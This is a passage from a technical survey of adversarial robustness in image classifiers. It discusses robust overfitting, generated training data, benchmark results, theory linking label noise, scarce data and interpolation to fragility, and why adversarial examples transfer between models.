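The simplest remedy is to stop training when robust error is lowest. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. This version had a robust test error of 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% of the version that did best on the test set.

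They compared this with other regularisers, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tuning the strength of each method. Cutout blanks out a random patch of every training image. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. The last method uses an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional images, which the network also trains on.

| Method | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
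|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% (version kept) |
| L1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| L2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% (51.4% in the paper's appendix) |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Additional images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of the other methods, when run to the end of training, did better than early stopping. Combining early stopping with a regulariser also helped little, except when the regulariser was additional data.

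Weak L1 and L2 penalties did not prevent robust overfitting. Strong penalties made the training and test curves coincide, but only because the network then performed badly on both sets. Closing the gap between training and test error is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

Robust overfitting had also distorted comparisons between defences. The published error for TRADES, 43.4%, came from a network whose training had stopped early. When Rice and colleagues also stopped plain PGD training early, using the same architecture and attack, its error was 42.3%. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the recent improvements on plain PGD training.

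Researchers still don't agree on the cause. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), experiments point to two main factors. One is a sharp loss landscape, in which small changes to the network's weights raise the loss steeply. The other is that the network memorises training images it can't classify robustly in a more general way. Early stopping and averaging the weights from different stages of training help only partly. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations, including the complexity of the functions that robust classification requires and the instability of the training process. Some of these explanations may describe the same problem. For example, a network that memorises difficult images may need finely balanced weights to do it, which would make the loss landscape sharp.

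### Generated images

Robust classification can need far more data than ordinary classification, so a shortage of training images is an obvious possible cause of robust overfitting. The additional images in the comparison above gave the lowest robust error, 40.2%, and seemed to prevent severe robust overfitting. The error was higher at the end of training mainly because it fluctuated between epochs, over a range of almost 10 percentage points.

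More recent work uses images generated by diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. Researchers usually train the diffusion model without additional real images, so although the generated images are new to the classifier, all the information in them comes from data the researchers already had.

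The best controlled test comes from Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They adversarially trained a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole image, for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10. They varied only the proportion of generated images, which came from a pool of 50 million, and measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255.

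| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

A network trained only on generated images was about 17 percentage points more robust than one trained only on real photographs. Its clean accuracy was also 17 points higher, so the network trained on real photographs had overfitted in the ordinary sense too. Vision transformers are especially prone to overfitting when data are limited. Convolutional networks gain less from generated images. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a WideResNet trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of 55.27% under AutoAttack, and a slightly shallower one trained with a million generated images reached 63.35%.

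With this much data, long training stops being harmful. Wu and colleagues didn't use early stopping, and training their transformer for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000 raised its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.52%. In the experiments by Rice and colleagues, networks got worse after far less training than this.

Some researchers have argued that fitting the training data more closely makes a network more robust, which is almost the opposite of the overfitting account. The longer runs show that a closer fit and greater robustness can occur together. The results of Haldar and colleagues for ordinary training also show this, if their attack was strong enough. But clean test accuracy also rose in the longer run, from 94.35% to 94.92%, so the network was learning patterns that hold for new images, and the greater robustness is not a benefit of overfitting.

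It is less clear why generated images work so well, since the model that produces them learned from data the classifier could have used directly. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality, the usual explanation, may not be the most important factor. They point out that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which might lead the network to rely on simpler patterns. To test this, they counted how many principal components of its internal representation the network needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. The number fell from 14 to 11 when training included generated images.

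But simpler representations can't fully explain robustness. Huang and colleagues also trained the classifier to imitate the diffusion model's internal representations. Without generated images, this raised the number of components from 14 to 42 and still improved robustness.

### The best results so far

The AutoAttack results below, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, show how much adversarial training has improved. They come from RobustBench and from Huang and colleagues. In the network names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width.

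| Training | Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | None | 0.0% |
| PGD (2018) | WideResNet-34-10 | None | 44.04% |
| PGD with early stopping (2020) | WideResNet-34-20 | None | 53.42% |
| With generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 63.96% |
| With generated images | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% |
| With generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% |
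| With generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million | 73.71% |

Data can't take all the credit for this progress, because the later networks are mostly larger and trained for longer.

The last network in the table led the RobustBench ranking in April 2026. A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification. The highest published figure as of late 2026 appears to be 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues reached by training a larger vision transformer for 10,000 epochs. The transformer's clean accuracy was 95.76%, so an attacker could still raise its error from about 4% to 25%.

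Memorising individual training images probably explains few of the remaining errors. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the 73.71% network and many smaller ones to learn how robustness depends on network size and the amount and quality of the data. With few exceptions, the smaller networks were trained on each generated image only once. Nearly every training image was therefore new to the network when it appeared, so error on training images could hardly differ from error on new images from the same generator. But generated images differ from real photographs, which could account for some of the errors on the real test set.

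Bartoldson and colleagues used these results to predict that, with unlimited, perfectly realistic images, robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end processors, unless training methods or network designs improve.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed volunteers images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also be about 90%. In the other 10% or so, the attack had changed the image so much that its original label no longer fitted, so these are not strictly adversarial examples. If the same share applies to the network of Wu and colleagues, about 10 of its 25 percentage points of robust error come from how the benchmark defines an attack, and about 15 are real mistakes.

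## How noisy labels, scarce data and perfect fitting make accurate models fragile

The main objection to the overfitting account is that easily fooled models often do very well on new data, where a model that had learned accidental patterns in its training data should make mistakes. Boundary tilting is one answer, and research on interpolation (fitting every training example exactly) has made that answer more precise. The same research has also found fragile models that did not overfit.

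### Fitting noise at almost no cost in accuracy

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) is about when a linear model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict nearly as well as possible. When there are more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the data. Bartlett and colleagues studied the set with the smallest L2 norm, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero. They found that the model predicts this well only if the directions that don't matter for prediction far outnumber the training examples.

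An invented example shows how a model can fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict new inputs accurately. Each input has a part that determines the value to predict, plus a faint random pattern of L2 length 1 spread over 1,000,000 unimportant directions. There are 10,000 training examples, and each recorded value is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low. Random patterns in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the model can fit each error by adding that example's pattern to its weights or subtracting it. A new input's pattern is also almost perpendicular to these, so each one changes the prediction by only about 0.001. The changes partly cancel, and together they shift the prediction by about 0.1.

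An attacker can choose a perturbation along the added weights instead of a random one. These weights have an L2 norm of about √10,000 = 100, so a perturbation of length 0.01 in their direction moves the prediction by 1. With a hundred times as many examples and directions, the error on clean inputs would still be about 0.1, but a perturbation of length 0.001 would move the prediction by 1.

This is another case of boundary tilting, because the model has put large weights on directions in which the data hardly vary. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that benign overfitting of noise can make the error under attack grow without limit, even when the true function is robust. Most of this theory concerns the L2 norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for other norms, whether overfitting is benign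 can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

### A wrong label near every input

For classification there is a simpler argument that applies to any kind of model. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, considered inputs that fall into N groups. All the inputs in a group have the same true class and lie within a distance ρ of the group's centre. Each training label is wrong with probability η. Let c/N be the share of inputs in the smallest group. If the number of training examples is at least

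(N/(ηc)) × ln(N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker with a budget of 2ρ can fool any classifier that fits all the training labels, on every input in the groups.

With that many examples, every group almost certainly contains at least one with a wrong label. A classifier that fits this example gives the wrong answer there. The mislabelled example and every other input in the group are within ρ of the centre, so the attacker can always reach the mislabelled example from any of them.

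With 100 equal groups and 1% of labels wrong, about 76,000 examples are enough for 95% certainty that every group contains a mislabelled one. A classifier that fits all these labels then has a robust error of 100%, but its test error can be zero because it might be wrong only at the mislabelled points. Collecting more data of the same quality makes the classifier less robust as long as it keeps fitting the wrong labels.

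The theorem's weak point is its attack budget of 2ρ. Two photographs of the same kind of object usually differ from each other by much more than published attacks change an image, so real photographs probably don't form groups as tight as the theorem requires. Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised labels alone would make them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem and shows that a model's built-in preferences can make label noise far more damaging. In its experiments, natural labelling mistakes did less harm than uniformly random ones.

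Sanyal and colleagues tested the mechanism on a toy problem. They took one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training examples by adding Gaussian noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. When the noise was faint, the examples of each digit were almost identical, so the network couldn't fit the flipped labels, and its robust error stayed low. With stronger noise, the examples differed enough for the network to fit every flipped label. At a noise variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of flipping rates, while robust error under a max-norm attack of size 64/255 jumped.

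They also looked at the network's internal representation at different stages of training. After 20 iterations, the network classified the clean examples correctly but had not yet fitted the flipped ones, and there were few adversarial examples. By iteration 160 it had fitted the flipped examples too, and there were many more adversarial examples, mostly clustered around flipped examples of the opposite class. This is fairly direct evidence for the mechanism, though only on two images. When Sanyal and colleagues randomised some labels in the full MNIST training set, robust error again rose much faster than test error.

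Adversarial training seems to reduce the fitting of noisy labels. With random labels on 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But if the experiment used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 had wrong labels, and the adversarially trained network still fitted almost nine in ten of those.

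Adversarial training also fails to fit some unusual but correctly labelled images, such as a rare kind of cat, because a single unusual image is hard to tell from a mislabelled one. Test sets contain similar images, so this may explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. When Sanyal and colleagues raised the L2 limit on training perturbations from 0 to 1, a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean training images fell from 99.98% to 86.03%, and its clean test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 81.62%.

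Correcting the labels would not be enough to make networks robust. Sanyal and colleagues argue that ordinary training also finds decision boundaries that are simpler than robustness requires. As evidence, they trained one network on the detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then combined its scores into broader classes. This network was harder to fool, at every perturbation size they tested, than one trained directly on the broader classes.

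### Robust classification can need far more data

Some models are fragile because they have too few training examples, even though every label is right. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite means, θ and −θ. Each mean has an L2 length of √d, where d is the number of features, so a typical feature has a mean of about 1 or −1. The standard deviation σ of the noise in each feature is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

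A single training example is enough for ordinary classification. The classifier uses the example as its weights, reversing the signs if the example belongs to the second class. With several examples, it uses their average. The table gives approximate results for 10,000 features with means of ±1 and a σ of 5.

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error, max-norm budget 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | 53% |
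| 2 | below 0.01% | 7% |
| 4 | below 0.01% | 0.03% |

Training on one example gives the right sign for only about 58% of the weights. That is enough to classify clean inputs accurately, because 10,000 small pieces of evidence add up. But the weights with the wrong sign are as large as those with the right sign, and an attacker can use both. Averaging more examples reduces the attacker's gain by shrinking the noise in the weights without shrinking the useful part.

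Schmidt and colleagues proved that about ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, for budgets ε from about d^(−1/4)/4 up to 1/4. With a fixed budget, four times as many features therefore require twice as many examples. They also proved that no method can do much better, since every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50% when given fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples.

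The proof of the lower limit draws the true mean θ at random and then estimates it from the training examples. With few examples, the best estimate is a vector z whose entries are all small. Given only the training data, new inputs of one class are centred on z and those of the other on −z. If no entry of z exceeds ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract z from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. Both classes are then centred on zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. The factor of log d arises because ε must be at least as large as the largest of the d entries.

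Overfitting only partly explains this result. The one-example classifier's weights do reflect random quirks of its training data. But the lower limit holds for every algorithm, however well regularised, so the problem here is the shortage of data.

In another model by Schmidt and colleagues, robustness requires more data because the classifier is linear. Each feature is exactly 1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more than half the time. One training example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs many more to be robust. A classifier that first rounds every feature to 1 or −1 needs only one example for robustness too, because the rounding cancels any max-norm attack smaller than 1. MNIST pixels are nearly binary, and adding a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images a network needed to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the same change made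 no significant difference.

Their experiments on photographs agree with the prediction that robust accuracy needs more training data than clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training set even under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Later researchers got large gains from generated images, which also suggests that a shortage of data had been limiting robust accuracy.

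### Perfect fitting without any noise

Fitting the training data exactly can also hurt robustness when the data contain no errors. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression in which the training values are exactly w*·x for some true weights w* of length 1. The features are independent normal variables with variance 1, and they outnumber the examples. The attacker can only move an input at right angles to w*, so the true value never changes.

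Let P be the squared error of the learned weights along w*, and Q the squared length of their part at right angles to it. The expected squared error is P + Q on clean inputs. Under an L2 attack with budget ε, it becomes

P + (1 + ε²)Q + √(8ε²Q(P + Q)/π)

The extra terms vanish when Q is zero, because the attacker can only exploit weight that points in a wrong direction. An L2 penalty shrinks all the weights, which lowers Q but raises P. The two errors count equally on clean inputs, where the best choice is no penalty, but Q counts for more under attack.

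With eight features per example, the interpolating weights with the smallest norm recover only an eighth of w*, and Q is about 0.11. Multiplying these weights by a number below 1 is a crude version of an L2 penalty:

| Weights multiplied by | Squared error on clean inputs | Squared error under attack, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fits the data exactly) | 0.875 | 1.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.906 | 1.011 |
| 0.2 | 0.955 | 0.997 |
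| 0 (always predicts zero) | 1 | 1 |

Of these models, the one that fits the training data perfectly performs best on clean inputs but worst under attack, where it does worse than a model that ignores its input.

Donhauser and colleagues found the same pattern in linear classifiers trained against max-norm attacks, on data in which a single feature determines the class. Weakening the L2 penalty kept raising the robust error, even after the classifier fitted every attacked training example. They conjecture an explanation close to Tanay and Griffin's point about smallest and average distances. With hardly any penalty, training maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest attacked example. In high dimensions the examples are nearly perpendicular to each other, so keeping the boundary far from each one means putting a little weight on many irrelevant features. A stronger penalty favours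 a large average distance and concentrates the weight on fewer features.

Flipping some of the training labels lowered the robust error of the unpenalised classifier. With enough wrong labels, it could no longer fit all the training data, so it avoided the harmful solution. A classifier with a well-chosen penalty was still more robust. Label noise therefore isn't always harmful in itself, and the damage in Sanyal and colleagues' theorem depends on the classifier fitting the noise.

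These results concern particular interpolating models, and Peng and Yang (2026) point out in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* that other models could fit the data exactly and be more robust. Their paper asks more broadly whether any method that interpolates, or nearly does, can be provably robust. Sanyal and colleagues' argument suggests a limit if the training values are noisy, because an attacker who can move an input onto a nearby training point makes the model reproduce that point's full error, regardless of its predictions between training points.

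### Training that prefers fragile networks

Even when the labels are clean and the classes are far apart, ordinary training may fail to find a robust network where one exists. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another and have an L2 length of √d, where d is the input dimension.

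Many networks can fit the same data, and the proof builds on earlier theorems about which ones training moves towards. With logistic loss and very small steps, gradient descent that fits all the examples moves towards networks that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for making the weights as small as possible while giving every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Solving this problem for a linear classifier gives the boundary furthest from the nearest example, but small weights in a network don't guarantee a distant boundary.

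Vardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with d perpendicular examples, half in each class, and two networks that have one neuron per example. With 10,000 features, the networks compare as follows.

| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each neuron's weights | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Constant added to each neuron's sum | −1 | 0 |
| Scores on the training examples | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
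| L2 change that reverses the class | at least 50 | 2.8 or less |

In the robust network, the constant of −1 keeps each neuron well below its threshold for every example but its own, so a small perturbation can affect only one neuron. In the fragile network, all the other neurons are exactly at their threshold, and a perturbation of length 2.8 can switch on all 5,000 neurons of the opposite class. Each changes the score by 0.0004, so together they change it by 2, from 1 to −1.

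Training tends to produce the fragile network because it has the smaller weights. A weak L2 penalty would have the same effect, which is a problem for the view that more regularisation is the remedy.

The general theorem covers every network that meets the first-order conditions, which make each neuron's weights a weighted sum of training examples. To attack an example of the positive class, multiply each training input by its label of 1 or −1, add the results, and subtract a multiple of that sum from the example. This never raises the input to a neuron that increases the positive-class score, and it raises the input to every neuron that decreases the score. The first part of the perturbation brings any inactive neurons of the second kind to the point where they switch on, and the rest lowers the score. With m examples divided fairly evenly between the classes, a perturbation of size about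 √(d/m) is enough. The same perturbation works for every example, with its sign reversed for the negative class.

The theorem covers only the training examples, and for randomly placed inputs it allows only about √d of them. In experiments with up to 1,000 features, Vardi and colleagues used as many as d^1.5 examples, and a single small perturbation still changed the predicted class of at least 92% of them. Varying the number of hidden neurons from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

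*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new inputs and larger training sets. Its data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres, where k isn't too large compared with d, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. With at least k(ln d)² training examples, which very likely include every cluster, the trained network classifies new inputs almost perfectly and doesn't overfit harmfully, however many neurons it has. Yet a perturbation of about √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost every new input. A network with one neuron per cluster classifies just as well and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

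Frei and colleagues draw their intuition from a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. Its score on a typical input is about 1, but its gradient has a length of about √(k/d), because it responds to movement towards any of the k clusters. The robust network responds only to the cluster the input belongs to. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained non-linear network is similarly sensitive to all k directions.

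This supports the linear account in a setting without overfitting, and it shows that perfect fitting doesn't always make a model fragile. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, also fits the training data exactly, but when the clusters are tight, fooling it takes a perturbation of about √d. However, real images don't form nearly perpendicular clusters, and the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer, so they don't show how much of an ordinary image network's vulnerability comes from this preference.

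### How linearity and estimation error combine

The analysis of linear classification by Vilucchio and colleagues contains a formula that brings the two accounts together. Let w⊥ be the part of the learned weights w at right angles to the true ones, which is the only part that a consistent attack (one that leaves the true rule's score unchanged) can use. The best L2 attack of this kind moves along w⊥ and shifts the learned score by ε‖w⊥‖. If the classifier has no constant term, the attack succeeds when

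ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|

Suppose that w has a length of 1, that the cosine of its angle with the true weights (the alignment) is 0.5, and that an input has a score of 0.1. Then ‖w⊥‖ is √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866, and the attacker needs a budget of 0.1/0.866, or about 0.115. An unrestricted attacker would need 0.1. Better alignment protects this input from consistent attacks but not from unrestricted ones:

| Alignment | Length of w⊥ | Budget for a consistent attack | Budget for an unrestricted attack |
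|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.115 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 0.229 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.709 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | none succeeds | 0.1 |

Estimation error determines the length of w⊥. Because the classifier is linear, the effects of changing each feature add up, which helps the attacker most under a max-norm budget. If the true rule uses one feature and the learned classifier spreads w⊥ evenly over 10,000 others, each of those weights is only 0.00866. Their absolute values add up to 86.6, so changing each of those features by 0.0012 is enough for the attack. If all of w⊥ were on a single feature, that feature would have to change by 0.115.

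Label noise, scarce data and weak regularisation can all lengthen w⊥. The attacker's gain is thus a product of both linearity and overfitting, so it is hard to attribute a classifier's vulnerability to just one of them.

### Whether larger models are more robust

A larger model can fit more noise, but Vilucchio and colleagues found that whether this makes it easier to fool depends on what counts as an error. In their setting, d hidden variables determine the class, and the classifier receives p features. When p is larger than d, the extra features are pure noise. The setting is mathematically similar to a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights, with p as the size of the network.

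Error under attack can be measured in three ways. The robust error counts every input that is misclassified under at least one attack within the budget. The consistent robust error counts only errors under consistent attacks. The consistent boundary error also leaves out inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The consistent robust error is therefore the clean error plus the consistent boundary error.

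| Measure | As features are added, over the range plotted | In the limit of extremely many features |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | Steady or slightly up | Not derived |
| Consistent robust error | Down | Up |
| Consistent boundary error | Steady or slightly up | Down |

Changes in clean error explain the pattern. Over the plotted range, extra features make the classifier more accurate, which lowers the consistent robust error but leaves more correct answers for an attacker to overturn. In the extreme limit, the learned weights lose their alignment with the true ones, so clean error and consistent robust error both rise, while the boundary error falls because fewer correct answers remain. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the same kind of data showed the same trends over the plotted range.

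The attacker in this model changes the hidden variables, not the features. The attacker therefore cannot exploit the classifier's weights on the pure-noise features, and the classifier can safely use those features to fit noise. An attacker who could change the features directly, as someone altering pixels can, could exploit those weights, as in the earlier example with a million unimportant directions.

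Vilucchio and colleagues suggest that these reversals may help explain why experiments on large networks disagree. To document the disagreement, they cite a 2024 overview and empirical analysis by Chen and colleagues of over-parameterisation, which means using more parameters than are needed to fit the data.

There is also a theoretical reason to want a large model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples more closely than the noise should allow. As *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states the result, the model's steepest slope must then be at least about

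√(nd/p)

times the amount by which it beats the noise level, up to logarithmic factors. Keeping the slope moderate therefore takes about nd parameters. For MNIST that is 60,000 × 784, or 47 million. A model with a hundredth as many would have to be about ten times as steep somewhere.

To fit noisy labels this closely, a function must rise and fall with the random label errors. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value on most inputs. Any given function with a maximum slope of L therefore has only a tiny chance of matching the errors, on the order of e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters offers roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the formula.

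The assumption about the data matters a lot. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes it, but *Does Order Matter* reports that the limit for general bounded data grows only like n^(1/d), which is 1.01 for MNIST and hardly a constraint.

Even where the stronger law holds, it doesn't guarantee that large models will fit noisy data smoothly, only that small ones can't. In Frei and colleagues' theorem, ordinary training leads to the fragile solution however many neurons the network has. Extra width helped a little when Rice and colleagues trained adversarially, so a larger network may help more when the training itself penalises vulnerability.

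## What transfer between models says about the two accounts

Attacks on a single model often can't show whether linearity or overfitting is responsible, because a poorly regularised model also tends to have large weights whose effects add up to help the attacker. The two accounts differ more clearly on whether the same attack should work on a second model. If it works because the first model fitted accidents of its training data, such as a few wrong labels, it should fail against a model trained on other data with other accidents. But an attack that exploits patterns that really distinguish the classes should also work against other models that have learned those patterns.

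Two invented linear classifiers, trained on separate samples for the same task, illustrate the difference. Each weight vector is the sum of a common part of length 1, which training on any sample would produce, and an accidental part of length a, which fits the quirks of one sample. Independent accidental parts are almost perpendicular to each other in high dimensions, and the example assumes they are also perpendicular to the common part. If an attacker moves an input an L2 distance ε along the first classifier's weight vector, that classifier's score shifts by ε√(1 + a²), but the second classifier's score shifts by only about ε/√(1 + a²).

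| Length of accidental part | Shift in the attacked classifier's score | Shift in the other classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | ε |
| 0.5 | 1.12ε | 0.89ε |
| 2 | 2.24ε | 0.45ε |

Overfitting makes the first classifier easier to attack directly, but the resulting adversarial examples work less well against the second. An attack that exploited only what the first classifier learned by overfitting would not change the second classifier's score.

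### Shared mistakes on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues tested the adversarial examples made for each of their MNIST models on the other models. Examples made for a linear classifier with moderate weight decay had an average distortion of 0.1. They caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3% in the two sigmoid networks, which are much more flexible models, although Gaussian noise of the same size had caused no errors. The linear classifier had not overfitted, since its test error of 9.4% was slightly below its training error of 10%.

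Models fooled by the same example also often assign it to the same wrong class. To explain this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights stay roughly the same whichever part of the data it learns from, because learning algorithms generalise. To test the idea, the researchers made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and to a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only near stored templates.

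| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the maxout network's wrong class, out of all examples that fooled the maxout network | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| The same, counting only examples that both models misclassified | 84.6% | 54.3% |

A model can match the maxout network's wrong answer only by making a mistake itself, so the figures imply that softmax regression misclassified about 65% of these examples and the RBF network about 29%.

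If mistakes fell evenly on the nine wrong digits, two models would agree only 11% of the time. But some digits look alike, and almost any classifier that misreads a 4 is likely to call it a 9. This could explain much of the RBF network's 54.3% agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues instead argued that the RBF network is partly linear, since it also matched softmax regression's class 53.6% of the time. Either way, the gap of 30 percentage points between softmax regression and the RBF network favours the linear account. Goodfellow and colleagues didn't claim that linear behaviour explains every shared mistake.

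Near-linearity alone doesn't make attacks transfer between models. The random networks in the theorems of 2020 to 2022 are nearly linear and easy to attack, but two independently drawn networks have almost perpendicular gradients, so an attack on one would barely affect the other. Linearity makes each model's regions of error broad, but the regions of different models overlap only if the models have also learned similar weights. Training can make the weights similar without any overfitting. In the theorems about training's bias towards fragile networks, for example, the attacker builds the perturbation from the training data alone, so the same perturbation works against every network the theorems cover.

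### What makes an attack transfer

An attacker who can't inspect the target can train a surrogate model and attack that instead. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used a linear approximation to work out when this succeeds. Under an L2 budget ε, an attack designed for the surrogate raises the target's loss by about

ε × ‖g‖ × cos φ

where g is the target's input gradient and φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. In a direct attack, cos φ is 1. The length of the surrogate's gradient doesn't matter, because the attacker uses only its direction. With 784 inputs, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with the gradient. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 is therefore less than a third as effective as a direct attack but about eight times as effective as noise.

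The third influence is how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies when the attacker retrains it on other samples from the same source. If it varies a lot, the attack may reach a local maximum of the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't have.

Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST 8s and 9s with support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, and small neural networks. They trained a weakly and a strongly regularised version of each, choosing settings that gave similar test accuracy. They trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker never queried the target.

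Strongly regularising the target made its gradients smaller and lowered its error under direct attack. Adversarial examples transferred better, on average, when the surrogate was strongly regularised, even if it had only a fifth of its training images. Both differences were statistically significant for every type of classifier. Attacks transferred less well from surrogates with more variable losses, and better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. The results were much the same for Android malware detectors.

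The least regularised models, which were the most likely to have fitted accidents of their training data, made the worst surrogates. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fitting such accidents causes transfer. The two invented classifiers show the same pattern. The effect of regularising the target supports the overfitting account, but only as an explanation of direct attacks. In the invented example, overfitting the second classifier makes its weight vector longer but also turns it away from the first classifier's. These two effects cancel, so an attack made for the first classifier works no better against the second.

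Attacks can transfer even when models don't have similar gradients. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradient, yet attacks made for most of the other models fooled them on the digit data. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attacker changed only a few features and so rarely affected every tree.

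*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that adversarially trained surrogates produced significantly more transferable attacks than ordinary ones. This agrees with the results on regularised surrogates, although adversarial training changes much more about a network than weight decay does.

### Learning from adversarial examples alone

The models may share real information about the classes. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined a feature as any number f(x) computed from the input, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With classes y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made y·f(x) as low as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this condition is non-robust.

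The sum of the 10,000 weak features in the earlier problem, suitably rescaled, is an example of a useful but non-robust feature. Its usefulness is 0.89 on clean inputs, but a max-norm change of 0.04 turns this into −0.89.

To test whether ordinary images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard classifier and then altered its training images. For each image, they picked a target class, perturbed the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5. To a person, the altered images look mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network only on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

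| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had only exploited accidents in the first classifier's training, the new network would have learned to associate those accidents with the labels. Ordinary test images don't contain them, so the network should have done no better than guessing, which would give 10% on CIFAR-10. It did better, so the perturbations must have carried patterns that also occur in new images of the target class.

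Another possible explanation for the random version is that a perturbation towards "cat" adds a faint trace of ordinary, robust cat features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this effect. The version with fixed targets is harder to explain this way, because every dog has the same wrong label. The visible content of the images therefore strongly favours the wrong answer, and a network that relied on it would misclassify the test images.

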